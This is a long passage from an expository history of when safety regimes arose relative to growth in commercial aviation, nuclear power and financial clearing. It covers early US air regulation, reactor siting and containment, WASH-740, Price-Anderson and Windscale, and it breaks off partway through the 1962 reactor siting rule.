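# Safety regimes in aviation, nuclear power and financial clearing: when they were built relative to growth

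## The three industries and how to compare safety with growth

Commercial aviation, nuclear power and financial clearing are industries in which one failure can harm large numbers of people who had no part in it. Clearing houses guarantee trades in financial contracts, so that one trader's bankruptcy does not cause the traders on the other side to fail. Writers on newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, often cite all three as industries that made a dangerous system reliable before they grew large. Testing that claim requires comparing when each industry grew with when its protections were introduced, and checking at each point whether those protections had any effect.

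### How an airliner gets permission to fly

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, gives three separate approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process of approving an aircraft's design and factory into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies. They then agree which rules apply to the design, and the FAA writes special conditions where existing rules do not fit. For each rule, the manufacturer plans how to show compliance, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA must find the method sound. FAA staff audit the factory, inspect the prototypes, and then authorise and oversee flight tests, and the manufacturer corrects any problems. The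 FAA then issues the type certificate for the design, followed by the production certificate once the manufacturer has shown that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly.

Every aircraft that leaves the factory still needs its own airworthiness certificate. The test, which the eCFR (the online text of US federal regulations) states for airworthiness approvals in general, is that the aircraft "conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation". The FAA can revoke the certificate if either condition stops being true, according to its *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. The agency also issues airworthiness directives, which the National Academies describe as corrections for unsafe conditions in aircraft that already hold certificates. Aircraft of one type share a design, so a crack in one can lead to an inspection of all of them.

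### Why a reactor stays hot after shutdown

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction very quickly, but they cannot stop the heat from the radioactive fragments that split uranium leaves in the fuel, which continue to decay. According to *The embers of fission*, a French educational page from La radioactivité, this decay heat is 7% of the reactor's full power one second after shutdown and about 1.5% an hour later. For a reactor that supplies about a million people, that is 190 megawatts after one second, enough to bring half a tonne of water to the boil every second, and roughly 40 megawatts after an hour.

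Nuclear fuel needs cooling long after the plant has stopped making electricity. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel can melt unless the water is replaced. Designers add emergency cooling for this case. It is one of the engineered safeguards, which are equipment for limiting an accident's consequences. An older form of protection was to build reactors far from people.

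The last barrier is containment, a sealed and often domed structure around the reactor, meant to hold radioactive material after an accident. It does not by itself cool the fuel. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how molten fuel might get past it by melting through the concrete floor or setting off a steam explosion. A more powerful core gives off more decay heat, so a building that would hold after a meltdown in a small reactor may not hold after one in a large reactor.

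### How a clearing house stands between buyer and seller

A central counterparty is a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (Cross, 2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia article, explains how central counterparties work.

Suppose A agrees to sell B 100 tonnes of sugar in three months at $500 a tonne. The clearing house replaces their contract with two, buying the sugar from A and selling it to B at the same price. A and B no longer depend on each other. Each deposits $5,000, a tenth of the contract's value, as initial margin, which is collateral against possible losses.

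The next day sugar rises to $520. A, who has promised to sell at $500, is $2,000 worse off and pays that sum to the clearing house as variation margin. The clearing house passes the money to B and neither gains nor loses, because its two contracts offset each other.

Then the price jumps to $610. A owes another $9,000 and cannot pay. The clearing house still owes B the $9,000, and it no longer has a seller to supply the sugar it promised to deliver. It finds a new seller at $610, so its books balance again. A's default has cost it $9,000, and A's initial margin covers $5,000 of that.

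The other $4,000 falls on the default fund, money pooled in advance for losses larger than a failed member's margin. *The Goldilocks Problem* (McPartland and Lewis, 2017) gives the order in which a clearing house draws on its resources. The defaulter's margin and its own contribution to the fund go first. If A had contributed $1,000, the remaining $3,000 would come from the clearing house's own capital and the other members, say $500 and $2,500 respectively. B still has the deal it agreed to.

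In practice A and B usually trade through member firms such as banks and brokers. If a client fails, the member has to pay, and the clearing house is exposed only if the member fails too.

The arrangement is weak when the price moves by more than the margin before the clearing house finds a replacement. In the example, the price rose 17% against margin of 10%. If A had held half the market, the clearing house's own buying would have pushed the price up further. Under current international standards, the default fund must be large enough to cover the failure of the largest member, or of the two largest. If losses go beyond that, many clearing houses can charge them to the surviving members or, as a last resort, cancel contracts.

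### Some shared vocabulary

Licensing means an operator needs a regulator's permission before starting and must keep to the licence's conditions afterwards. US reactors, for example, originally needed a permit to build and then a licence to load fuel and run.

Redundancy is spare equipment for the same job, such as a second pump. It helps only if the spare does not fail for the same reason as the original. A second pump on the same power cable adds little protection, because a cable fault stops both pumps.

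Defence in depth means using several different barriers, each meant to work if the one before it fails. Examples are emergency cooling backed by containment in nuclear power and margin backed by a default fund in financial clearing.

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator has to make the argument, which is different from showing that it complies with a regulator's rules.

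Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with output. It is the hardest of the five to assign a date to, because no legislature enacts it.

### More units, larger units, greater dependence

"Scale" can mean three things, and an industry can grow in one sense while standing still in another.

The simplest measure of growth is the number of units in use. The world had 374 nuclear plants in operation at the end of 1985, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2009), the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026 it has 415, according to GRS, a German reactor safety organisation. By this measure nuclear power has hardly grown in forty years, so it made any safety improvements in that time without the pressure of rapid expansion. Air travel has kept growing. *The World of Air Transport in 2017*, from ICAO, the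 United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports 36.7 million scheduled departures that year. At a rate of one fatal accident per million departures, an industry with a million departures a year would have one fatal accident a year, while one with 36.7 million would have about 37, or one every ten days. An industry that doubles in size has to halve its accident rate to keep the number of accidents the same.

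Larger units are a different problem, because experience with small ones may not carry over. Walker and Wellock recount that in the late 1960s American manufacturers were designing reactors of 800 and 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much above 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", which meant building much larger units from calculations based on small ones before anyone had operated the sizes in between.

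The third sense is dependence, the share of society that relies on the industry. By 2018 almost two thirds of privately negotiated interest rate contracts, measured by face value, went through central counterparties, according to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018). That share could rise to nine tenths without any new central counterparty opening, and the failure of one would then be far more serious.

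Traffic statistics mix these senses. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Air Transportation Growth and Economic Growth, 1950-2020* records a 31% jump in passenger traffic in 1970 and attributes it mainly to the Boeing 747, a much larger airliner. But the Soviet Union joined ICAO in the same year. *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980* puts the traffic of its airline, Aeroflot, at 49 billion passenger miles, against 237 billion for all other members. Adding Aeroflot would raise the total by about a fifth without any new aircraft, so a good part of the jump may come from including an airline that wasn't counted before.

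### When protection came, and whether it worked

Safety measures can come before an industry grows, while it grows, or after a disaster. US federal aircraft certification began in 1926, when airlines were tiny, after aviation leaders had lobbied for it. Engineers developed emergency cooling for large reactors while utilities were ordering those reactors. Nuclear operators set up their worldwide system of mutual inspection after the Chernobyl accident.

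The categories overlap, because a safety regime can respond to disaster and still come before most of an industry's growth. Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of mid-air collisions, when air traffic was only about a fifth of its 1970 level, assuming it grew steadily at its average rate for those decades. In clearing, the safety rule was itself a cause of growth, because the leaders of the G20 group of large economies committed in 2009, after the financial crisis, to making central clearing compulsory for standardised contracts.

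None of these dates shows that a protection worked. A regulator may exist only on paper. Cross notes that after the Kuala Lumpur commodities clearing house failed in 1984, a Malaysian government report found that the commissioner in charge of the market had no powers. Or a regulator may have powers but too few staff. Between 1965 and 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, enlarged its regulatory staff by about 50% while its caseload rose by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. A regulator can also have divided priorities. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, stresses that Congress had made the same commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. And when accidents become rarer after a rule is introduced, the cause may be something else, such as better engines.

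Better evidence comes from comparing operators that had more of a protection with operators that had less. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that, among American reactors, a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported safety events a month later on, even after many statistical controls. This is some evidence that licensing improved safety, but not proof. Time under review can include time in a queue, and most reportable events are minor, so fewer of them need not mean a lower chance of a meltdown.

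### The main dates

Comparing when aviation and its safety rules began requires choosing which events count as first. Provenzo (1979), in *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line*, gives the usual starting point for airlines, a Florida flying-boat service that lasted three months in 1914. For safety rules, ICAO identifies the Paris Convention of 1919 as the first truly international agreement on civil aviation. American federal rules began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* calls the "cornerstone" of federal regulation.

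The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* distinguishes three nuclear power plants that could each be called the first. Obninsk in the Soviet Union was the first to supply electricity to a grid, in 1954; Calder Hall in Britain was the first full-scale plant, in 1956; and Shippingport in Pennsylvania was the first commercial pressurised-water reactor, in 1957. Clearing houses have no clear starting date because traders' associations took on the guarantee gradually during the nineteenth century. Their first rules were private and bound only their members.

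Growth rates from an industry's first few years mean little, since anything grows fast from almost nothing, so the table covers periods when each industry was already in regular business. The nuclear rate comes from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power*, a 2004 speech. Which accident led to the most change is a matter of judgment. In aviation, the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, which killed 128 people, is a strong candidate because it began the series of accidents that the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* gives as the reason for the agency's creation. In clearing, the decisive event was a crisis that the clearing houses themselves came through well.

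| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Financial clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1914, Florida | 1956, Calder Hall (first grid supply 1954, Obninsk) | Nineteenth century, by degrees |
| First binding safety rule | 1919, Paris Convention; 1926, US Air Commerce Act | 1954, US Atomic Energy Act | Private rulebooks first; common international standards in 2012 |
| Fastest growth | 1950–1970: passenger miles up 14% a year | Early 1970s: capacity up about 30% a year | After 2009, as governments made clearing compulsory |
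| Accident or failure that changed most | 1956, Grand Canyon collision | 1986, Chernobyl | 2007–2009 financial crisis |

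## Air travel and the first federal rules, 1903–1938

American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, the year the United States began licensing aircraft and pilots. By 1938 they carried more than a million. On these figures, federal regulation came before most of the growth in airline travel, although the number of aircraft had already multiplied once, during the First World War. The airlines' accident rate rose in the first years of the federal rules before it fell.

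### Flying without a licence

The Wright brothers' first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and for a decade afterwards most American aeroplanes came from back-yard builders. The First World War increased manufacturers' deliveries to the government and foreign buyers from 49 aeroplanes in 1914 to 14,020 in 1918, according to *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*, a handbook from the manufacturers' association (Modley, 1945). In 1921, total US production was 302 aeroplanes.

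After the First World War, the army sold surplus planes cheaply. Many went to barnstormers, pilots who toured the country performing stunts and selling rides, and no federal law stopped a beginner from buying a plane and taking up paying passengers. The Post Office, which began flying mail in 1918, lost more than thirty pilots in about nine years. Nobody knows how dangerous barnstorming was per mile, because federal law did not require owners to register aircraft or report crashes. The official accident series that Modley reprints start in 1927, so there is no civil accident rate from before the rules to compare with later rates.

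Other governments regulated aviation before the United States did. Britain began licensing its aircraft and pilots in 1919. The Paris Convention of the same year required an aircraft crossing a border to have a certificate of airworthiness and its pilot to have a certificate of competency. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

The United States had little air passenger traffic for a law to protect. The first year-round passenger service over the US mainland, between Los Angeles and San Diego, began only in March 1925, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96*.

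### Why the industry wanted a law

In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the archivist Charles Downs lists the problems airlines faced in 1925: a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no airports or marked routes. A federal certificate would give passengers and insurers some way to tell a sound aircraft from a bad one. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", though Downs thinks this was not quite accurate. A 1925 law had opened the mail routes to private contractors, and big investors were forming companies to fly them.

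Congress argued mostly about whether federal law should cover flights within a single state. The Senate's bill covered only interstate and international flights, while the House's covered all flying. The compromise required everyone using the airways to obey federal traffic rules, but only interstate and international operators needed federal licences. Downs points out that this ignored the danger of mixing regulated and unregulated aircraft in the same sky.

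The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* put one official, the Secretary of Commerce, in charge of both promoting and regulating civil aviation. The Secretary's first duty was to "foster air commerce". The Secretary also had to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots, write traffic rules, and investigate accidents and publish their causes. The Secretary could set up designated routes, called civil airways, and run the lights and other navigation aids along them. The act left airports to local government and private business.

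### The first regulations

Hoover put William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had helped draft the law, in charge of a new Aeronautics Branch. MacCracken worked out the rules in meetings with the aviation community, and they took effect on 31 December 1926. They fill a small booklet, the Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927), and some are surprisingly exact.

Wings had to meet a load factor, the multiple of the aircraft's weight that the structure must bear. The highest required factor was 6.5 for an aeroplane of up to 2,500 pounds and 4 for one over 13,500 pounds. To check performance, an inspector divided the loaded weight by the horsepower and, separately, by the wing area in square feet. The product of the two results could not exceed 200, and their sum could not exceed 30. For example, a 3,200-pound aeroplane with 200 horsepower and 320 square feet of wing passes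 because its results are 16 and 10, with a product of 160 and a sum of 26. An aeroplane that failed this check could still qualify by taking off within 1,000 feet, climbing 250 feet in the next minute and landing within 1,000 feet.

A manufacturer building many identical aeroplanes could apply for a type certificate. It submitted drawings and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer, and an inspector compared a sample aeroplane with the drawings before flight tests. The manufacturer then had to swear every quarter that it was still following the approved design. A new type of engine had to run for 50 hours on a test bench, five of them at full throttle.

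Only transport pilots could carry paying passengers anywhere, and they needed 200 hours of solo flying and a medical examination. Owners had to inspect a licensed aeroplane within the 24 hours before a flight and more thoroughly after every 100 hours in the air. Pleasure aircraft needed an identification mark but no licence, even when they crossed state lines.

The first official inspection came before the regulations. Inspector Ralph Lockwood tested a Stinson Detroiter on 7 December 1926, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, on 29 March 1927 (FAA, 2012).

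Enforcement was weak. The law set a penalty of $500, but the FAA records that the usual fine was $25, mostly for drunk pilots, and that 54% of violators in fiscal year 1928 received no penalty. The enforcement section later consisted of a chief, an assistant and a clerk.

### What happened to the accident rate

The table uses the Civil Aeronautics Administration's figures for domestic airlines, as Modley prints them. The second column is the number of fatal accidents multiplied by the miles flown per fatal accident.

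| Year | Plane-miles flown (millions) | Fatal accidents | Plane-miles per fatal accident (millions) | Deaths per million plane-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 5.8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| 1928 | 10.4 | 11 | 0.9 | 2.21 |
| 1929 | 22.4 | 21 | 1.1 | 1.61 |
| 1930 | 32.0 | 9 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| 1933 | 48.8 | 9 | 5.4 | 0.57 |
| 1936 | 63.8 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| 1938 | 69.7 | 5 | 13.9 | 0.50 |

Although licensing was already in force, fatal airline accidents rose fivefold between 1927 and 1929, while airline flying almost quadrupled. The safety record improved from 1930, and by 1938 airlines flew twelve times as far as in 1927 with about the same number of fatal accidents.

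The record for passengers was less steady. TIME's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reports 22 million passenger-miles flown for each passenger killed in 1933, 10 million in 1936, and 22 million again in 1938. Fatal crashes had become rarer, but the average number of deaths in each rose from about three in 1933 to nearly eight in 1936. The 1933 deaths also included people on the ground, who are not counted in the passenger rate.

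The choice of denominator could also mislead people at the time. Papers Past's *Aeroplane Flying*, a newspaper report of a stockbrokers' review, gives 173,405 airline passengers and 18 deaths in 1929, or about 10 deaths per 100,000 passengers carried. The brokers compared this favourably with a rate of 20.9 for car accidents. But the car figure appears to be annual deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, while the airline figure is roughly deaths per 100,000 journeys. Someone who flew ten times a year would have faced an annual risk about ten times the brokers' airline figure.

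### Rules, aircraft and airways

Army flying is a useful comparison because it did not depend on Commerce Department licences. In Modley's figures, the Army's fatal accidents fell from 0.58 per 1,000 flying hours in 1921 to 0.17 in 1926, and to 0.06 in 1938. Much of this improvement came before civil licensing existed. The Army had its own orders and training, so its flying was still governed by rules, but a large improvement was possible without the Air Commerce Act.

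British figures support the same conclusion. According to Papers Past's *One Accident*, the Air Ministry counted one accident that killed or injured someone on board for every 357,000 aircraft miles in 1919–24, and one for every 1,279,000 miles in 1925–29. Britain had licensing throughout both periods, so the introduction of licensing cannot explain the difference.

However, safety improved much faster for American airlines than for other American flying. Between 1927 and 1938, the distance flown per fatal accident rose almost tenfold for airlines and 2.4-fold for what Modley calls personal flying. Airlines had stricter rules, but they also had better aircraft and made the most use of the airways. Speed also accounts for some of the gap, because a faster aircraft covers more miles between accidents even if each hour in the air is just as dangerous.

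The Aeronautics Branch lit its first airway beacon near Moline, Illinois, in December 1926 and closed the last gap in the lighted transcontinental route in January 1929. By that June, seven radio stations marked continuous courses from Omaha to New York and from Key West to Havana. Each station sent overlapping signals that merged into a steady tone when the plane was on course, so pilots could follow the route without seeing the ground.

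An internal study at the Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, gives some idea of which dangers remained. In *Preliminary Analysis of Accidents in Scheduled Air Commerce*, Humphreys, Edgerton and DeVore (1938) reviewed 112 airline accidents between January 1934 and February 1938. Twenty-eight were fatal, and 21 of those happened in bad weather. They attributed 64 of the 112 accidents to pilots and found that aircraft failures had caused at least three of the fatal ones. One airline pilot's list of cockpit duties ran to 87 items, including balancing the mail forms before each stop.

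The group also did not think newer aircraft were always safer. Nine of the 28 aircraft in fatal accidents were less than a year old, though that may partly reflect how many new aircraft the airlines were buying. The group suggested longer testing before airlines put new models into service.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the licensing rules. They probably helped keep weak aircraft and unqualified pilots out of airline service, but the Army and British figures suggest much of the improvement would have happened without them. The act deserves more credit if its public spending is counted along with its regulation, since the lights and radio stations came from the same law.

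### Investigating its own airways

The arrangement that paid for the beacons also created a conflict of interest. If an airliner crashed because a radio signal had failed, the agency that ran the station chose the investigators. Blaming the pilot protected the agency, and bad publicity hurt the industry it was supposed to foster. Congress later gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar pair of tasks, promoting and regulating nuclear power.

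In a 1938 study marked confidential, Humphreys and colleagues found that failed navigation aids had contributed to seven accidents, and that two more might not have happened if a teletype weather service had not been withdrawn, presumably to save money. Yet they also argued that the absence of an aid, "no matter how badly needed", could not reasonably count as a cause of any accident, since pilots should not rely on equipment that does not exist. That reasoning rules out underinvestment in the airways as a cause before any inquiry begins, even when the investigators are candid.

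### Two famous crashes and the 1938 act

On 31 March 1931, a wing broke off a Fokker airliner over Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including Knute Rockne, the nationally famous Notre Dame football coach. The Aeronautics Branch had certified the model. It was legally required to publish the causes of crashes, but had been keeping its findings on individual crashes private. Under pressure from the press, it offered several explanations in turn before grounding the model that May. The suspected cause was the wing's glued wooden structure, which moisture could weaken from within. The owner's inspections listed in the first regulations covered a wing's external bracing and covering, but not its interior.

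In 1934, Congress amended the law to provide for accident hearings, compulsory testimony, published statements of probable cause, and minimum safety standards for airlines (U.S. Congress, 1934). The investigators still worked for the agency that ran the airways.

In May 1935 a Transcontinental & Western Air airliner, low on fuel and flying in fog, crashed in Missouri and killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce largely blamed the airline and its staff. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed the Bureau, particularly its navigation aids. Because the Bureau was itself under suspicion, it was hard to defend letting it judge the case. Thirteen more fatal airline accidents followed in 1936 and 1937.

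The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 split federal oversight of aviation among three bodies (Wallin, 2023, *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*). A five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority set policy, an administrator carried it out, and a separate three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. The crashes explain why Congress created the board better than they explain the rest of the act. Airlines had asked for new legislation, and much of the act controlled routes and fares, with provisions copied almost word for word from railway law.

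In 1939, the first full year of the new system, airlines had only two fatal accidents, or one for every 41 million miles flown. One more would have cut the miles flown per accident by a third, so the figure is weak evidence that the board improved safety. There was little time to gather more before President Roosevelt's reorganisation abolished the board on 30 June 1940 and moved its staff into the new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. Investigators and rule-makers were again in the same agency, although a different one now ran the airways.

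## Distance and containment before commercial reactors, 1942–1962

American aviation officials learned which aircraft were dangerous by investigating crashes, which were common in the 1920s. Reactor designers could not learn from accidents in the same way. *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), quotes the physicist Edward Teller's explanation that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic".

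By 1962 the United States had containment buildings, a permanent safety committee, a licensing law and a rule on where reactors could be built, but only a few commercial nuclear plants. This is the clearest case among the three industries of safety measures preceding commercial growth, but most of those measures rested on calculations that nobody had been able to test.

### Miles of empty land

The first reactor ran in December 1942 beneath the stands of a University of Chicago sports field, at such low power that little radioactive material built up in it. The wartime plutonium reactors were far more powerful, and the government put them at Hanford, Washington, largely because the site was isolated. The early government reactors had no containment buildings, so distance was the public's main protection if one failed.

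In June 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, chaired by Teller, to judge the hazards of each government reactor. The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would prevent it. If members could think of a worse accident, they rejected the designer's analysis as inadequate. The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should come from operating experience instead, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Impatient colleagues called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The committee could only advise, and the Commission did not consult it on how to weigh safety against the rest of the atomic programme.

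By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that its owner must control:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the fission products, the radioactive fragments left by split uranium, escaped in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and evacuation time. Even so, someone at the boundary would receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which can kill.

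For a research reactor of 100 kilowatts, the square root of the power in kilowatts is 10, so the radius is a tenth of a mile, or about 530 feet. A large campus could fit that. A reactor of 10 megawatts needs one mile. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, needs just over 17 miles.

The area inside the boundary grows in proportion to the reactor's power. It is about 3 square miles at 10 megawatts and about 940 at 3,000 megawatts, roughly three times the land area of New York City. Utilities wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines, but no utility could buy and empty that much land near a city. Large reactors would have to stay in remote places unless another safeguard replaced distance.

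### Steel in place of distance

The first civilian reactor was a small one at North Carolina State College. According to *Part II*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the college chose a type whose chain reaction weakened as it heated up, which made a runaway reaction very unlikely. The college also added interlocks, and it used dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage.

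The college needed approval before it had a finished design, so the Atomic Energy Commission gave permission in two steps. The college could start building once it had dealt with the most important safety questions, but the Commission withheld the fuel until the college had settled the rest and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. Clifford Beck, the physicist who began the project, later joined the Commission and drafted its siting rule.

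Power reactors posed a different problem because they held so much radioactive material. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller calculated that a day after shutdown, a plant producing 60 megawatts of electricity would still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. They thought no reactor could be foolproof, since "any system can be defeated by a great enough fool". They also distinguished between a plant's workers, who knowingly accept a risk, and its neighbours, who may have no knowledge of the reactor or interest in it. They considered preventing harm to the neighbours a moral obligation.

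In the early 1950s, General Electric's designers substituted containment for distance by enclosing a prototype submarine reactor in a large steel sphere at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. If the cooling system burst, the sphere was meant to hold the steam and any radioactive material that escaped with it. The Argonne laboratory near Chicago soon put a research reactor inside a gas-tight concrete building. Westinghouse then made containment a major feature of Shippingport, the Pennsylvania power station that started up in December 1957. Mazuzan and Walker write that every American power reactor design after that included containment, except for some gas-cooled reactors and a few experimental ones at remote sites.

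Designers built containment before any commercial plant had needed it, partly for safety and partly because it let them build in places that the old distance formula ruled out.

### One commission, two jobs

Until 1954 the Commission owned almost every American reactor, though the campus reactor was an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors under licence, and required the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The act's two-stage licensing followed the pattern of the campus reactor. For reactors still at the development stage, the act limited the Commission to the minimum regulation consistent with public health and safety. The Commission put every early power reactor in that class.

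Congress gave both jobs to one agency because two agencies would have competed for the same few experts. But the commissioners worried more about stifling the industry than about failing to restrain it. One of them, the chemist Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". That year, the staff who evaluated reactor hazards were an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries. A year later, the staff included 14 professionals.

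In 1956 the Commission let a group of companies start building a fast breeder reactor, a novel type that makes more fuel than it burns, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. Its own safety committee, by then renamed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reported unfavourably on the plan, and the Commission did not want to publish the committee's reports. Formal protections existed, but the Commission was also responsible for promoting reactors and could overrule its safety advisers.

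### A worst case in dollars and deaths

Private ownership raised the question of who would pay for an accident. Insurers formed syndicates and offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. Manufacturers and utilities said this was not enough. Consolidated Edison, which was planning a reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, said it would build the plant but not load fuel until Congress solved the problem.

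Congress asked for an estimate of the possible damage, and the Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the work. The result was the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its document number, WASH-740. The researchers imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a major city, with an accident after 180 days of operation. They worked through three cases in different weather:

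- If the fission products left the core but stayed inside the containment building, injuries were unlikely.
- If the gases, the iodine and 1% of the strontium escaped, between 2 and 900 people would die.
- If half of all the fission products escaped, the estimates ran from no deaths to 3,400, with up to 43,000 injuries and between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage.

The researchers were much less sure how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to give a number, and those who agreed to guess put the chance of a major release beyond the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The researchers warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

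They nevertheless took the most pessimistic guess and applied it to 100 reactors, which gives one major release every thousand years. At 3,000 deaths each, that averages three deaths a year, or about one chance in 50 million for any one American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. This average is a poor measure of the problem Congress was facing, because car deaths happen a few at a time and insurers can plan for them, while a reactor accident could bring thousands of deaths and billions of dollars in claims at once. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* records that a 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion.

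### Did limited liability make reactors safer?

The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957, added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million and limited the industry's liability to the total. The $500 million had no technical basis. James Ramey, the congressional staff director who suggested it, chose the halfway point between zero and $1 billion.

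In 1956 the $560 million limit had looked generous. Libby had testified that even a total release from a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would do at most $200 million of damage. WASH-740 then put the worst case for a larger reactor at $7 billion, of which $560 million would have covered about 8 percent. Congress kept the limit anyway. The Commission's staff had wanted no limit, arguing that any figure would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation.

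The act made growth possible. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago without it. Chet Holifield, a California congressman who favoured nuclear power but wanted reactors on isolated government sites, objected to the act for that reason. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, the public should not have to bear it, and that the scheme would encourage companies to take undue risks.

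The effect on safety depended on the size of the accident. For the first $60 million, insurers set premiums partly by a reactor's location and containment, so a safer design could save its owner money. Above $560 million this incentive disappeared. Spending more on containment to reduce the damage from a possible accident from $7 billion to $1 billion would not have reduced the owner's liability. Owners still had a strong reason to prevent accidents, since even a minor one could wreck an expensive plant, but they had less reason to limit the damage from the worst ones.

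The act's clearest contribution to safety came from amendments that Senator Clinton Anderson attached after the Lagoona Beach dispute. They gave the safeguards committee a permanent basis in law, required it to review every power reactor and publish its reports, and made public hearings compulsory. Holifield also proposed forbidding the Commission to license a reactor that the committee had reported against, but the House overwhelmingly rejected this. Airlines had hoped that federal certificates would persuade insurers to cover them, whereas reactor builders got federal money to cover what insurers would not, as part of a deal that included stronger safety review.

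### Windscale

On 10 October 1957, five weeks after Eisenhower signed the act, operators at Windscale in north-west England found uranium fuel on fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Fans cooled the reactor by blowing air through its graphite core and out of a tall chimney. The reactor had no containment building, and a sealed one would not have worked because the design constantly released its cooling air.

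It did have filters at the top of the chimney. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, had insisted on them after construction had begun, and colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly. During the fire, the filters caught much of the radioactive dust. A good deal of the iodine passed through as vapour and settled on pasture, and the authorities had farmers pour away milk from about 200 square miles.

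Windscale was more like Hanford than Shippingport. Windscale and Hanford were both military sites whose reactors lacked containment, but Hanford had far more empty land around it. Windscale's reactor produced about 180 megawatts of heat, for which the American formula gives an exclusion radius of just over four miles. The village of Seascale was about two miles away. The filters reduced the harm considerably, but no British rule required them, and they were installed because one senior scientist had pressed for them. Chernobyl, nearly thirty years later, had neither such filters nor a full containment building.

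### The siting rule of 1962

American regulators accepted containment as a substitute for distance well before they had a rule for how much distance it could replace. They judged each site separately, and a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota, showed in 1958 how difficult this was. The company calculated that if the core melted and the containment leaked at its specified rate, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the thyroid absorbs radioactive iodine.) The safeguards committee and the Commission's staff thought this dose was much too high, but they approved the site on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and the company acquired more land.

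Beck's staff proposed fixed minimum distances in 1959, including 10 to 20 miles between a large reactor and a large city. Utilities and manufacturers objected that the public would remember the figures, and the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew them. A second draft, in 1961, drew similar complaints. In the Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), an American Standards Association committee asked it to consider relaxing the distances further in light of the recent accident at SL-1, an army reactor in Idaho. The accident had killed three operators, but little radioactive material had travelled far. Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected that the rule would keep the nuclear-powered ship *Savannah* out of New York Harbor. The Commission's staff then rewrote the draft to give more weight to engineered safeguards, copying whole sections from an industry association's version.

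The final rule, 10 CFR 100, took effect in the summer of 1962. It required an applicant to assume a serious accident and work out three distances:

- **The exclusion area** had to be large enough that a person on its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- **The low population zone** around it had to keep to the same limits for a person on its outer edge throughout the accident.
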